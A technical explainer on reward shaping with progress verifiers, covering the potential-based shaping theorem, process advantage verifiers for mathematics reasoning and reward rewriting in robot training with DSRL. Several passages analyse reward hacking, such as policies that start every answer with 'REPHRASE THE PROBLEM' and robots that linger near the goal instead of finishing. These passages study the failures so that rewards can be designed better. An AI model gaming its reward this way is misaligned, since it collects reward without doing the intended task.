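Here γ is the discount factor, and Φ, the potential, is a function that assigns each state a number. A progress score can serve as Φ. By the theorem, adding F to the reward does not change which policies are optimal. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the task, no other form of added reward has this guarantee.

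Their proof uses the Bellman equation, which relates the value of a state to the values of the states that follow it. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives a more direct one, which adds up the shaping rewards over an attempt. The table does this for an attempt of four steps, with run A's scores and a discount factor of 0.9 in the last column:

| Step | Discounted shaping reward | Run A, γ = 0.9 |
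|---|---|---|
| 1 | γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) | 0.225 |
| 2 | γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) | 0.180 |
| 3 | γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂) | 0.142 |
| 4 | γ⁴Φ(s₄) − γ³Φ(s₃) | −0.547 |
| Sum | γ⁴Φ(s₄) − Φ(s₀) | 0 |

In the discounted sum of shaping rewards, each potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. Over an attempt of N steps, the sum is γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). If the final potential is 0, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which is fixed before the first action. Shaping therefore shifts every policy's average return by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same, and optimal and near-optimal policies remain so.

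The same argument applies from any later state. Shaping turns the value Q(s, a) into Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Because Φ(s) is the same for every action, the differences in value between actions do not change.

Discounting also penalizes waiting. At a score of 0.75 and γ = 0.9, each waiting step earns a shaping reward of 0.9 × 0.75 − 0.75 = −0.075. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a loop can still contain steps with a positive shaping reward. However, going round the loop cannot raise the total.

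### The conditions

The theorem doesn't require the potential to be accurate. If the theorem's three conditions hold, even random scores leave the best policy unchanged, so a verifier's mistakes about partial progress can't make a different policy optimal.

The potential must depend only on the state, and its value must be fixed by the time the learner leaves that state. A language model's state includes all the text so far, so any score for a partial solution qualifies. A robot verifier that watches the whole video so far also qualifies if the state includes that video. The rescaled progress curves of Chen and colleagues do not qualify, because the first frame's score depends on what the robot does later. A prompted verifier may also give different scores for the same state, so training has to store the first score and use it both when the learner enters the state and when it leaves. Otherwise,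 the terms will cancel only on average.

The discount factor in F must be the one that the learner uses. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, show what happens if training leaves it out and pays the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s). The discounted total over an endless attempt is then

−Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ) · [Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + γ²Φ(s₃) + …]

The sum in brackets is the discounted total of the scores, so rewarding the change in score again amounts to rewarding the score itself, with a weight of 1 − γ. With this weight, waiting forever at 0.75 contributes 0.75, measured from when the waiting begins, while reaching 1 and staying there contributes 1. So waiting is attractive only when finishing is risky, as in the bottle example.

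Tan and colleagues trained real robots on three tasks and report average success of 85.0% with potential-based shaping and 41.3% when the reward was the plain difference in progress scores. With the plain difference, the robots learned to reach states that were good enough and stay there. Their version of the plain difference also lacks a separate success reward, so the missing discount factor may explain only part of the drop.

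Finally, the potential of every terminal state must be 0. Grześ gives an example with two end states. One has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, while the other has no reward and a potential of 1,000. If these potentials aren't set to 0, the last step is worth 100 + 10γ for the first and 1,000γ for the second, so the agent prefers the end state with no reward whenever γ is above about 0.1. Recent work on robots follows this rule. *Event2Reward* (2026) trains a progress model, freezes it, uses the discounted change in its score as a reward, and sets the potential of terminal states to 0. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same shaping formula.

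Even when all three conditions hold, the theorem guarantees only that shaping preserves the goal defined by the success reward. To avoid human monitoring, Tan and colleagues count a task as complete when the verifier's own progress score reaches 0.95. The best policy under that reward is the one best at getting the score to 0.95, and if the verifier misjudges finished attempts, shaping does not correct the error.

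### Time limits and changing verifiers

Many attempts end because time runs out. If the training code treats the last state of such an attempt as an end state, the potential there is 0 and run B loses the 0.75 it had gained. The same state can keep its usual potential in attempts that pass through it and continue.

If the code treats the time limit as an interruption and keeps the verifier's score, the term γᴺΦ(s_N) remains, and it depends on the robot's actions. For run B with γ = 0.99, the term is 0.99¹⁰ × 0.75, or about 0.68. In the grid experiments of Khabibullaev and Dandekar, where attempts could last 324 steps, it was at most 4% of the largest potential. Without discounting, the term does not shrink as attempts get longer.

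A critic can remove this remainder. When an attempt is interrupted, many algorithms add the critic's estimate of the return that would have followed. A critic trained on shaped rewards estimates the ordinary value minus Φ(s_N), which cancels the remainder if the critic is accurate. Also setting the final potential to 0 would subtract the last score twice.

Updating the verifier during training causes a similar problem. Suppose a robot arrives in a state that the verifier scores at 0.5, and an update then raises the score of that state to 0.6. If training adds 0.5 on arrival and subtracts 0.6 on departure, the robot loses 0.1 because of the update. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that the guarantee survives if training uses each state's potential from the time of the visit:

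F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

Here t and t′ are the times when the learner arrived in s and s′. In the example, training would keep using 0.5, and the terms would cancel as before. The potential does not have to converge. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this result to keep improving its potential throughout training.

The proof follows one attempt from start to finish, but an off-policy critic combines records from many attempts. The record of entering a state may contain an old verifier's score for that state, while the record of leaving it contains a new verifier's score. Rescoring the whole replay buffer after each verifier update restores a single potential but requires many more verifier calls. Freezing the verifier, as in *Event2Reward*, avoids this mismatch.

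### Where the faster learning comes from

Shaping can help a learner even though it leaves the best policy unchanged. The theorem compares policies by their true average returns, which the learner does not know. The learner has to choose actions from estimates, and shaping changes those estimates early in training.

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, made this exact for Q-learning, a simple method that keeps a table of values Q(s, a). After each step it moves the entry for (s, a) in proportion to an error, which is the difference between a new estimate and the old one. With shaping, the error is

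r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The same terms in another order are

r + γ · [max Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

Given the same experience, a learner that receives shaping rewards based on a potential function Φ makes the same updates throughout training as one that gets no shaping reward but starts with Φ(s) added to every value-table entry for state s. The two learners also choose actions in the same way if the choice depends only on the differences between values, as it does in most common methods.

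In run A, a learner that starts with a table of zeros and gets only the success reward has an error of 0 after the first movement, so it learns nothing from that movement. With shaping and no discounting, the error is 0.25, so the movement's value rises after one try. Wiewiora notes that with a small table, setting the starting values directly would be simpler. Shaping is more useful with a neural network, which has no table to fill in. Shaping is no longer equivalent to setting the starting values if the potential changes during training, because starting values cannot reflect later updates.

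The ideal potential is V*(s), the expected return from state s under the best policy. Adding the shaping reward then makes the total reward for each step equal, on average, to the action's advantage under the best policy, which is 0 for a best action and negative for a worse one. A learner could then find the best policy by looking only one step ahead. Most progress scores measure something else, such as the share of the task completed. They are still safe as potentials, but they give less precise guidance.

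*Unpacking Reward Shaping* (2022) analyzes theoretically how much shaping can improve sample efficiency. It studies an algorithm that explores by adding a bonus for rarely tried actions, and uses the shaping term to adjust both the bonuses and the value estimates. This lets the algorithm ignore large parts of the state space. Its bound on regret, the reward lost during learning compared with the best policy, depends less on the number of states and the length of an attempt. The benefit depends on the quality of the shaping term. The result applies to this modified algorithm and does not predict how much adding a verifier to SAC or GRPO would reduce the samples needed.

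Shaping also helps mainly while the critic's estimates are poor. Khabibullaev and Dandekar show that if the critic has learned exactly the ordinary value minus the potential, the errors are the same with and without shaping.

### How a wrong potential slows learning

By Wiewiora's equivalence, a wrong potential is equivalent to wrong starting values. If the states on the right route have low potentials, the learner starts with low values for them and rarely visits them, so it collects little evidence that the values are wrong. Wiewiora cites earlier results showing that when starting values are below the true ones, the number of steps needed to first reach the goal can grow exponentially with the size of the task. If the starting values are too high and actions have predictable results, the number grows only polynomially, because the learner tries each promising action and corrects its value.

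*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) warns that a bad potential can slow learning arbitrarily. A policy may therefore not learn the task within a fixed training budget, even though shaping leaves the best policy unchanged.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested this with two potentials, one based on the straight-line distance to the goal and the other on the shortest path around obstacles. To cross the lava, the agent had to find the single opening, which could mean moving sideways or away from the goal. The agent saw a square of either 7 × 7 or 5 × 5 cells. The researchers measured the average success rate over all of training, with ten runs per condition.

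| Task and view | No shaping | Straight-line distance | Shortest path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lava, 7 × 7 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Lava, 5 × 5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| Wall, 7 × 7 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Wall, 5 × 5 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.65 |

On the lava task, shaping with the shortest-path distance helped with both views, though with the larger view its advantage over no shaping was barely statistically significant. The straight-line distance did not help, and on the wall task with the smaller view it clearly slowed learning. A robot verifier that scores progress by how close the bottle looks to the target could mislead in the same way if the arm first has to move around an obstacle.

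With the larger view, the straight-line potential also raised the share of attempts that ended in lava early in training from 22.5% to 53.3%. This follows from the rule that the potential is 0 when an attempt ends. The researchers used negative distances, so the potential rose from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal. Stepping into lava ended the attempt and so also raised the potential to 0. Halfway to the goal, this gave a shaping reward of about 0.5, compared with at most 0.12 for a step in the right direction. Over a whole attempt, dying gave no more shaping reward than reaching the goal, but an untrained policy had not yet learned this.

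A score between 0 and 1 has the opposite effect, because any ending subtracts the current score from the reward. This discourages early failure, but it also reduces the reward for the final, successful step.

The low figure for the shortest path on the wall task is harder to explain. Three of the ten agents with shaping never learned and moved in loops, while all ten without shaping learned. With negative potentials, an agent receives a small positive reward for every step it stands still, and in the failed runs agents collected more undiscounted reward when they timed out than when they reached the goal. Khabibullaev and Dandekar therefore added 1 to the potential, which turned the reward for standing still into a small penalty. Two of ten agents still never learned, so the cause remains unknown.

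### Giving partial credit to failures

If GRPO uses only the total reward of each attempt, potential-based shaping cannot provide a learning signal for groups in which every attempt gets the same reward. All attempts in a group start from the same problem, so shaping adds the same −Φ(s₀) to each total, and subtracting the group mean removes it. Ranking failed attempts requires leaving some of them with part of their progress reward, which removes the guarantee that shaping preserves the optimal policy.

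*Tev* (2026), which builds long tasks for AI agents, deliberately rewards agents with the change in a progress score that reaches 1 only when the task's verifier accepts the result. A successful attempt therefore always gets more total reward than a failed one, and a failed attempt that came close gets more than one that did not.

This ranks individual attempts correctly but can misorder policies. If a score starts at 0, a policy that always stops at 0.75 earns 0.75 on average. A policy that succeeds 70% of the time and otherwise ends at 0 earns only 0.70, so training would favour the policy that never succeeds. Whether this happens in practice depends on how often agents face such a choice. Setlur and colleagues also start from a potential, but they measure progress by the change in a second policy's chance of success.

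## Measuring progress by another policy's chance of success

Potential-based shaping does not specify what the progress score should measure. Setlur and colleagues use the chance that a second policy, the prover, would reach the right answer from the current point. They train a model, called a process advantage verifier (PAV), to predict how much each step changes that chance. They also credit each step only with its own reward, whereas ordinary shaping credits a step with the sum of all the rewards that follow it.

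### The step reward

Let π be the policy in training and μ the prover. Q_μ(s, a) is the chance that the prover reaches the right answer if it takes over after step a. V_μ(s) is its chance if it takes over just before that step. The step reward is the prover's advantage:

A_μ(s, a) = Q_μ(s, a) − V_μ(s)

In a written solution, the state after a step is the previous text plus that step. V_μ(s) therefore equals Q_μ for the previous step, so one verifier that scores partial solutions can supply both terms.

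Suppose the policy makes a mistake in the last line of the cookie problem, and the prover's chance of success is 0.5 at the start, a number invented for this example.

| Step | Prover's chance afterwards | Change, credited to this step | Changes from this step to the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 2 = 8 dozen | 0.6 | +0.1 | −0.5 |
| 8 × 12 = 96 cookies | 0.9 | +0.3 | −0.6 |
| 96 / 16 = 5 | 0 | −0.9 | −0.9 |

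GRPO would give all three lines the same advantage. The third column instead rewards the two correct lines and penalizes only the mistake.

### The update

A policy-gradient method changes the log-probability of each sampled step in proportion to a weight. With a success reward, the expected weight is Q_π(s, a), the policy's own chance of success after the step. Setlur and colleagues add a second term to the quantity they maximize:

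J(π) + α · Σ_h E[A_μ(s_h, a_h)]

Here J(π) is the policy's success rate, h is the step number, and α is the weight on the prover-based reward. In the second term, the states s_h come from attempts by the previous version of the policy, and only the next step a_h comes from π.

Because the states in the second term are fixed, changing π affects only the choice of step in each state. The gradient for one state is

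∇ Σ_a π(a | s) · A_μ(s, a) = Σ_a π(a | s) · ∇log π(a | s) · A_μ(s, a)

Adding the usual gradient of J(π) gives the full update:

Σ_h ∇log π(a_h | s_h) · [Q_π(s_h, a_h) + α · A_μ(s_h, a_h)]

Setlur and colleagues call the bracketed expression the effective reward. The result of a finished attempt gives a noisy estimate of Q_π, and the verifier provides A_μ.

### Why each step must keep its own credit

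The update would be different if training paid A_μ as an ordinary reward. The learner would then add up all the rewards from a step to the end of the attempt, as in the last column of the table. The intermediate chances cancel, as they do in potential-based shaping, so the sum is

R − V_μ(s_h)

where R is 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The correct line "8 × 12 = 96" now gets 0 − 0.6 = −0.6, because the attempt later failed.

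The term V_μ(s_h) is a baseline, a number that does not depend on which step the policy chose. Its average effect on the update is zero:

Σ_a π(a | s) · ∇log π(a | s) · V_μ(s) = V_μ(s) · ∇ Σ_a π(a | s) = V_μ(s) · ∇1 = 0

Only R remains, so the expected update is 1 + α times the update from the success reward alone, whichever prover supplied the scores. The baseline can still make individual updates less noisy.

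*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) uses the same cancellation to prove that using any prover policy μ's advantage as the step reward leaves the best policy unchanged. The expected total of these advantages is J(π) − J(μ), and J(μ) is constant. If the verifier is imperfect, the paper's bound on the resulting loss grows with the number of steps and with how poorly the verifier's training data covers the states that policies can reach.

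Crediting each change only to its own step avoids the collapse but loses this guarantee. Setlur and colleagues argue that the best policy is preserved because A_μ has the form of potential-based shaping, but the shaping theorem applies only to a learner that maximizes the sum of the rewards.

For example, suppose the trained policy succeeds 100% of the time after step X and 90% after step Y, while the prover succeeds 20% of the time after X and 40% after Y. With α = 5, and leaving out V_μ because it is the same for both steps, the weights are 1.0 + 5 × 0.2 = 2.0 for X and 0.9 + 5 × 0.4 = 2.9 for Y. The update favours Y, although X is better for the policy. It would favour X only if α were below 0.5.

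### Why the policy cannot be its own prover

If μ = π, the prover's advantage is Q_π(s, a) − V_π(s). V_π(s) is again a baseline, so it has no effect on average. The bracket in the update becomes (1 + α) · Q_π(s, a), which is equivalent to raising the learning rate.

Setlur and colleagues treat VinePPO (Kazemnejad et al., 2024) as this special case. VinePPO estimates the policy's own advantages by completing each partial solution several times. This can still help, because averaging several completions gives a less noisy estimate than one final result. Setlur and colleagues assume exact values in their theoretical comparison, so it leaves out that benefit.

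### Provers that are too weak or too strong

A different prover helps only if its chance of success changes from step to step. A very weak prover almost always fails, whichever step it starts from, and a very strong one almost always succeeds, even after a wrong line, because it can ignore the line and solve the problem another way. Both therefore have advantages close to 0.

This seems to conflict with the result that the best shaping potential is the best policy's expected return. With that potential, a step gets a negative reward only if it lowers a perfect solver's chance of success. Few lines in a mathematical solution do, since a perfect solver can start again. The potential is accurate, but it offers little help to a policy that cannot recover from its mistakes.

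Best-of-K provers show both limits. A best-of-K prover samples K completions from the base policy and succeeds if any of them is right, assuming that it can recognize a right answer. If the base policy succeeds with probability Q, the prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − Q)ᴷ. The table shows how much different steps raise these chances:

| Base policy's chance, before and after | Gain for base policy | Gain for K = 4 | Gain for K = 32 |
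|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.02 | 0.010 | 0.038 | 0.201 |
| 0.05 to 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.158 | 0.159 |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.200 | 0.178 | 0.00001 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.200 | 0.008 | 0.00000 |

For K = 4, increasing Q from 0.05 to 0.10 raises the prover's chance from 0.185 to 0.344. A small change in Q changes the prover's chance by K(1 − Q)ᴷ⁻¹ times as much. This factor is above 1 when Q is below about 0.37 for K = 4 and about 0.11 for K = 32. A larger K therefore helps with problems that the policy almost never solves, but removes the signal from other problems.

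Setlur and colleagues tested this in beam search, which extends several partial solutions at once and keeps the best-scoring ones. With Gemma 2B, an open 2-billion-parameter language model, K = 4 worked better than 2, 8, 16 or 32. They also tried separate models as provers. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma, the weaker 9-billion-parameter model was a better prover than the larger model itself.

### Two conditions for a useful prover

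Setlur and colleagues state a theorem about how much one small update improves the policy. It assumes exact values and a separate adjustable number for every step in every state. With learning rate η and some positive constant C, their bound is

improvement ≥ C · η · (average variance of A_μ + average of A_μ · A_π)

The variance is taken over the steps that π might take in the same state. The theorem therefore requires the prover to distinguish between those steps, without ranking them in a way that strongly conflicts with π's own chances of success.

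The published proof drops a minus sign, so it does not establish the bound. Expanding the same update directly, with α = 1 and a small learning rate, gives

improvement ≈ η · (average of A_π² + average of A_μ · A_π)

The prover's variance no longer counts by itself, but both conditions still matter because the product A_μ · A_π is large and positive only if the prover distinguishes between the steps and ranks them mostly as the policy does.

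Suppose two steps are equally likely, and the first raises the policy's chance of success by 0.02 while the second lowers it by 0.02. Without a prover, the improvement is 0.0004η. If the prover's advantages are +0.2 for the first step and −0.2 for the second, its term adds 0.004η, making the improvement 11 times as large. If the prover's advantages are reversed, the total is −0.0036η, so the policy gets worse. If the policy's chance of success is the same whichever step it takes, no prover can improve its success rate in a single small update.

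A best-of-K prover always satisfies the second condition because its chance of success, 1 − (1 − Q)ᴷ, rises with the base policy's chance, Q. It therefore ranks the steps in a state in the same order as the base policy does and changes only the size of the differences between them. A separate model can rank the steps differently, which may correct the policy's mistakes or add new ones.

### A hidden sequence

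Setlur and colleagues first tested the idea on a small artificial task, using exact values so verifier errors could not affect the result. The policy writes ten tokens from a vocabulary of 15 and succeeds if they contain a hidden sequence of five, such as 3 6 0 3 5.

If the latest tokens match the start of the hidden sequence, the prover in this task gives the next correct token extra weight. If every other token has a weight of 1, a prover with strength 10 picks the correct one 10/24, or about 42%, of the time. The policy began by imitating a weaker version of this prover, with strength 5.

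With the prover of strength 10, the policy reached 100% accuracy in under 1,000 training iterations (an earlier version of the paper reports 350), while training on the success reward alone took more than 10,000. Only provers with strengths between 8 and 15 helped. Outside that range, the advantages were close to 0 in most states, which is consistent with the best-of-K calculation.

### Results on mathematics problems

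In the main experiments, Setlur and colleagues could not compute the prover's chances of success exactly, so they trained a verifier to estimate them. For each base policy, they fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on more than 300,000 partial solutions, each with a soft label based on 20 completions of that partial solution.

Concentrating the labels around the first step in a solution from which no completion succeeded worked better than choosing solutions at random, especially with little data. Sampling many different solutions worked best with a small budget, while running more completions from each partial solution worked best with a larger one.

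The team fine-tuned Gemma 2B and 9B policies on solutions from MATH, then on the policies' own correct solutions, and then trained them with reinforcement learning. The comparison runs used a learned outcome reward model (ORM) without the prover term.

| | Gemma 2B | Gemma 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Training iterations | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Weight α | 5 | 3 |
| Final accuracy with the prover term, mean of three runs | 25.8% | 55.7% |
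| Lead over the ORM alone, from the training curves | 7 points | 6 points |
| Sample-efficiency factor | 6 | 5 |

The paper's text gives a lead of more than 7 points for both models, but the 9B curve is marked with 6. The three runs with the prover term differed by less than 0.3 points, so the result does not depend on a lucky run. The test set has only 500 problems, so each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about 4 points either way. The lead is probably real, but its exact size is uncertain.

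The best prover for both the 2B and 9B policies was the original 2B model, before reinforcement learning. It was weaker than the 9B policy from the start, and the 2B policy overtook it within a few updates. The fixed verifier still remained useful throughout training, so the gain cannot come only from imitating a better solver.

Setlur and colleagues attribute the gain to better exploration. The prover term can reward a promising step in a failed attempt, which makes the policy more likely to try that step again. Their sampling results fit this explanation. With up to 128 sampled solutions per problem, the 2B policy trained with the prover term found a correct answer to over 7 percentage points more problems than the 2B policy trained on the ORM alone. With 64 or more samples, the ORM-trained policy did worse than the model before reinforcement learning, perhaps because its solutions had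 become too similar.

The savings in computation were smaller than the savings in iterations because the implementation scored each partial solution separately. With about ten steps per solution, scoring took roughly ten times as much computation per batch as with an ORM. The 2B policy needed 2.5 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations with the prover term, and about 2.4 times as many (5.9 × 10¹⁸) without it, to reach the same accuracy.

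These figures cover only the reinforcement learning, not the computation needed to make the verifier. Labeling 300,000 partial solutions by finishing each one 20 times takes about 6 million completions. If each training batch held 32 attempts, the 10,000-iteration run used 320,000 attempts. Even if an average completion is half as long as a full attempt, the labels required generating about nine times as much text as the run. A developer can reuse the verifier, but for a single training run of this size, producing the labels takes more computation than the prover term saves.

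### Paying the chance instead of the change

Setlur and colleagues also tried rewarding each step with Q_μ, the prover's chance of success after the step, instead of A_μ, the change in that chance. With strong provers, the policy learned to begin every answer with the line "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". If a strong prover solves a problem 90% of the time, it still does so after the policy restates the question. The reward for the restatement is 0.9 under Q_μ and about 0 under A_μ.

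The paper describes these policies as only rephrasing the questions and failing to solve them. Its four printed examples are slightly less extreme, since in each one the policy restates the question and then attempts a solution, and one of the four answers is right. When asked how many four-person committees a club of 25 can form, the policy sets up the correct formula but answers 104,005 instead of 12,650.

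In the idealized update, Q_μ and A_μ have the same effect because they differ only by the baseline V_μ(s). Real training samples only a few steps from each state, so it can keep reinforcing a harmless opening line because it has not sampled a better one. "Rewarding Progress" attributes the advantage of A_μ to a reduction in this sampling noise. Q-values cause a more serious problem when training adds up the step rewards. Jia and colleagues prove that for some tasks, using Q-values as those rewards makes a worse policy optimal.

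Setlur and colleagues saw a similar failure when they used the base policy's chance of success as the step reward. Earlier work had used this score to choose among solutions. Test accuracy soon fell while the training reward kept rising, so this was reward hacking.

Rewarding the change in the prover's chance of success removes the undeserved reward for rephrasing, but it does not make a strong prover informative. To get a better signal from the 9B prover, the researchers discounted its success by how many more steps it needed, so that a useful line would earn a reward for shortening the rest of the solution. The discounted 9B prover still trained the 2B policy less well than the 2B prover did without the discount. The researchers think this is because the strong prover tends to start over with its own solution, so it needs about the same number of steps whatever the policy has written.

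### Longer reasoning

Some newer models write long chains of thought in which they try an approach, check it and change direction. *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measures progress over these longer stretches of reasoning instead of single lines. It extends the original work but is not an independent replication, because Setlur and one other researcher worked on both.

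The method divides the reasoning into episodes, which end where the model writes words such as "Wait" or "Alternatively". The prover is the same model, but told that time is up and it must answer now. It therefore acts differently from the policy, which can keep reasoning. An episode earns a positive reward if it makes an immediate answer more likely to be right. If the model would already answer correctly 80% of the time and another episode doesn't change that, the episode earns no reward.

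The reinforcement-learning version stops the reasoning at a random point and samples several attempts from there. Half continue reasoning and half answer immediately, and the method compares their rewards within one group. Continuing gets a higher relative reward only if it leads to more correct answers. Qu and colleagues use a single reward for each sampled attempt because this fits existing training code. A bonus summed over a whole attempt would mostly reduce to its final result, so the extra signal probably comes from comparing attempts that start from the same stopping point.

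They tested two models with 1.5 billion parameters on five sets of mathematics problems:

| Starting model | Before training | GRPO | With the progress bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 54.5% | 55.0% | 55.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 44.9% | 46.0% | 47.1% |

The paper describes this as two to three times the improvement from GRPO. The ratio is correct, but the bonus adds only about one percentage point to GRPO's average accuracy. The paper notes that both starting models had already been trained with reinforcement learning or on the outputs of a model trained that way, which left less room for improvement.

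The bonus also shortened the reasoning, with about 1.5 times the token efficiency of GRPO. A length penalty did not work as well. On DeepScaleR, it reduced average accuracy to 50.8%, below the model's starting accuracy.

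## Off-policy training: adding progress rewards to stored robot attempts

An off-policy learner such as soft actor-critic (SAC) trains on records in a replay buffer, each of which includes a numerical reward. After the robot finishes an attempt, a program can therefore use a verifier to score the recording and change the stored rewards before the learner uses them. Kwok and colleagues tested this on LIBERO's ketchup task. Their learner steered a large pretrained policy rather than moving the arm itself, using a method called DSRL that other teams have also used to test robot reward models.

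### Steering a fixed policy through its noise

*Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning* (Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues, 2025) introduced DSRL for diffusion policies and the closely related flow policies. These policies learn from human demonstrations and produce a movement by refining a vector of random noise in several passes. In the versions DSRL uses, the same camera image and noise always give the same movement, but different noise can give a different one. For example, one noise vector might send the arm to a ketchup bottle and another to the bottle beside it.

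DSRL trains a small network to choose the large policy's input noise, which is normally random, and leaves the large policy's weights unchanged. The large policy then counts as part of the environment, and the noise replaces the action in SAC's target.

In *OGPO* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning such policies, each record in the buffer holds the state, the noise, the reward and the next state. The reward enters the target only as the stored number r. Changing r in the stored records therefore changes the values the critic learns, but not the update rules, the networks or the way the robot acts. The same formula applies to good and bad rewards, so a bad reward can still change the goal the robot is trained to reach.

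Steering makes it practical to train policies such as π0, a 3.3-billion-parameter model that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. π0 plans 50 movements at a time, each described by 32 numbers, so its noise vector has 1,600. Wagenmaker and colleagues had the small network choose only 32 numbers and repeated them for all 50 movements. In their LIBERO experiment, the robot carried out 20 of the planned movements before the network chose new noise.

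DSRL learns quickly even without a verifier. On a LIBERO task with a packet of cream cheese, π0's success rate rose from about 20% to about 100% in roughly 10,000 samples. On a real arm, π0 turned on a toaster in 5 of 20 trials before training and in 18 of 20 after 80 training attempts. However, DSRL can only choose among movements that the fixed policy can produce, so a progress reward may help it find the right noise sooner but cannot add a missing skill.

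### From a finished attempt to a trained critic

Kwok and colleagues add the verifier in five steps:

1. The robot makes an attempt, and the program records the states, noise choices, rewards and camera frames.
2. When the attempt ends, the program picks a few frames, evenly spaced from start to finish.
3. The verifier reads the instruction and the frames and scores how far the task has come at each one. This gives a progress score ρ_t between 0 and 1.
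4. The program replaces each environment reward with r_t = r_t^env + λρ_t, where λ is the weight on the score.
5. The rewritten records go into the replay buffer, and SAC trains its critic on random batches from it.

Because the verifier scores each attempt after it ends, a slow verifier does not delay the robot's movements. Off-policy training also reuses each score many times. In the LIBERO settings of Wagenmaker and colleagues, each update takes 20 gradient steps on batches of 256 records. If training makes one update per new record, it draws each record about 5,120 times on average. The verifier has to score an attempt only once, but at that rate the critic trains on any scoring mistake thousands of times.

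### The ketchup experiment

Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned π0 on the ketchup task alone. Their verifier was Qwen 3.6 35B, an open vision-language model that they prompted without further training. It scored 10 frames per attempt on a 20-level scale. They used the expected score and averaged three evaluations. They set the weight λ to 1. The baseline used the same policy, optimizer, settings and random seeds, but received only the environment's sparse reward. They trained five seeds per condition for 1.5 million environment steps each and measured success with the simulator's check.

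The sample-efficiency factor was about 1.8 for target success rates between 0.2 and 0.6, meaning the baseline needed about 1.8 times as many steps to reach these targets as the run with progress rewards. Average success at the end of training was 0.76 with the progress reward and 0.69 without it.

Both figures are well below the near-perfect success rate that DSRL reached on the cream cheese task without a verifier. The two teams' set-ups may differ in other ways, but the task seems to affect success more than the reward does here. The gain on one task is therefore weak evidence of the gain on another.

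### Rewriting only the successes

By default, the program adds progress rewards only to successful attempts, and failed ones keep their original rewards. This matters because the formula adds the verifier's score rather than the change in score, which can make waiting near the goal more rewarding than finishing. If a robot holds the bottle over the target until time runs out, the attempt fails and earns no progress reward.

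The rule also protects against many of the verifier's mistakes. A verifier might give a high score to a robot that has picked up the wrong bottle, but the simulator's check marks the attempt as a failure, so the score never reaches the critic. The rule reduces computation too, since only successful attempts need scoring.

The rule does not remove the incentive to finish late. The strength of this incentive depends on the environment's own reward, which Kwok and colleagues call sparse without giving its values. It could be 1 for success and 0 otherwise. In the LIBERO experiment of Wagenmaker and colleagues, the reward was −1 at every step until the robot succeeded and 0 when it did. This is strictly a step penalty rather than a success reward, but it also contains no information about progress.

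The table compares the two possibilities with λ = 1 and no discounting. The first robot's scores are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and it finishes at step 4. The others reach 0.75 at step 3 and then wait.

| Attempt | Total if success earns 1 | Total if each unfinished step earns −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Finishes at step 4 | 3.5 | −0.5 |
| Waits, then finishes at step 10 | 8.0 | −2.0 |
| Waits until time runs out at step 10 | 0 | −10.0 |
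| The same failure, if failures are also rewritten | 6.75 | −3.25 |

With a reward of 1 for success, a robot that delays before finishing earns more than twice as much as one that finishes promptly. With the step penalty, finishing promptly earns the most, even if the program also rewrites failures, because each step with the task unfinished earns −1 plus a score of at most 1, which is never positive. A λ well above 1 would make delaying more rewarding again. If Kwok and colleagues kept the step penalty from the original DSRL experiment, their reward was considerably safer than the formula suggests.

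They report no test for reward hacking. The simulator's success rate, which serves as a true reward, rose, so the policy did not sacrifice success for higher progress rewards. But the success rate counts slow and quick successes equally. Plotting it alongside the length and total progress reward of successful attempts would show whether the policy had learned to prolong them. Their code can also add progress rewards to failed attempts. Comparing the two settings would show how much it matters to limit these rewards to successful attempts, but they do not report this comparison.

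### Where the speed-up can come from

Under the default setting, a robot that drops the bottle just short of the target gets the same reward as one that never touches it. If the ketchup runs used this setting, the common argument that progress rewards help by distinguishing near misses from hopeless attempts cannot explain their result. The verifier also gives no help under this setting until the robot first succeeds, so the first success has to come from the pretrained policy.

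What the rewriting does is spread the news of a success over the whole attempt. Suppose a robot is about to grasp the bottle, in a state that the verifier scores at 0.5, and the buffer holds ten attempts with each of two noise choices. Eight attempts succeeded after the first choice and two after the second. Since only successes get the extra 0.5, the average added reward is 0.40 for the first choice and 0.10 for the second. The critic can learn this difference from the records of that one step. With a sparse reward, the value of success first has to pass back from the end of the attempt. (Real states never repeat exactly, so the network averages over similar ones.)

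A fixed bonus of 0.5 for every step of a successful attempt would create exactly the same difference without a verifier. So would a bonus based on elapsed time, which would probably resemble the verifier's scores, since those rose almost in step with time on RoboRewardBench. Kwok and colleagues report no comparison with either bonus. Their result is good evidence that rewriting rewards this way speeds up learning on the ketchup task, but it does not show how much of the gain depends on the verifier's scores.

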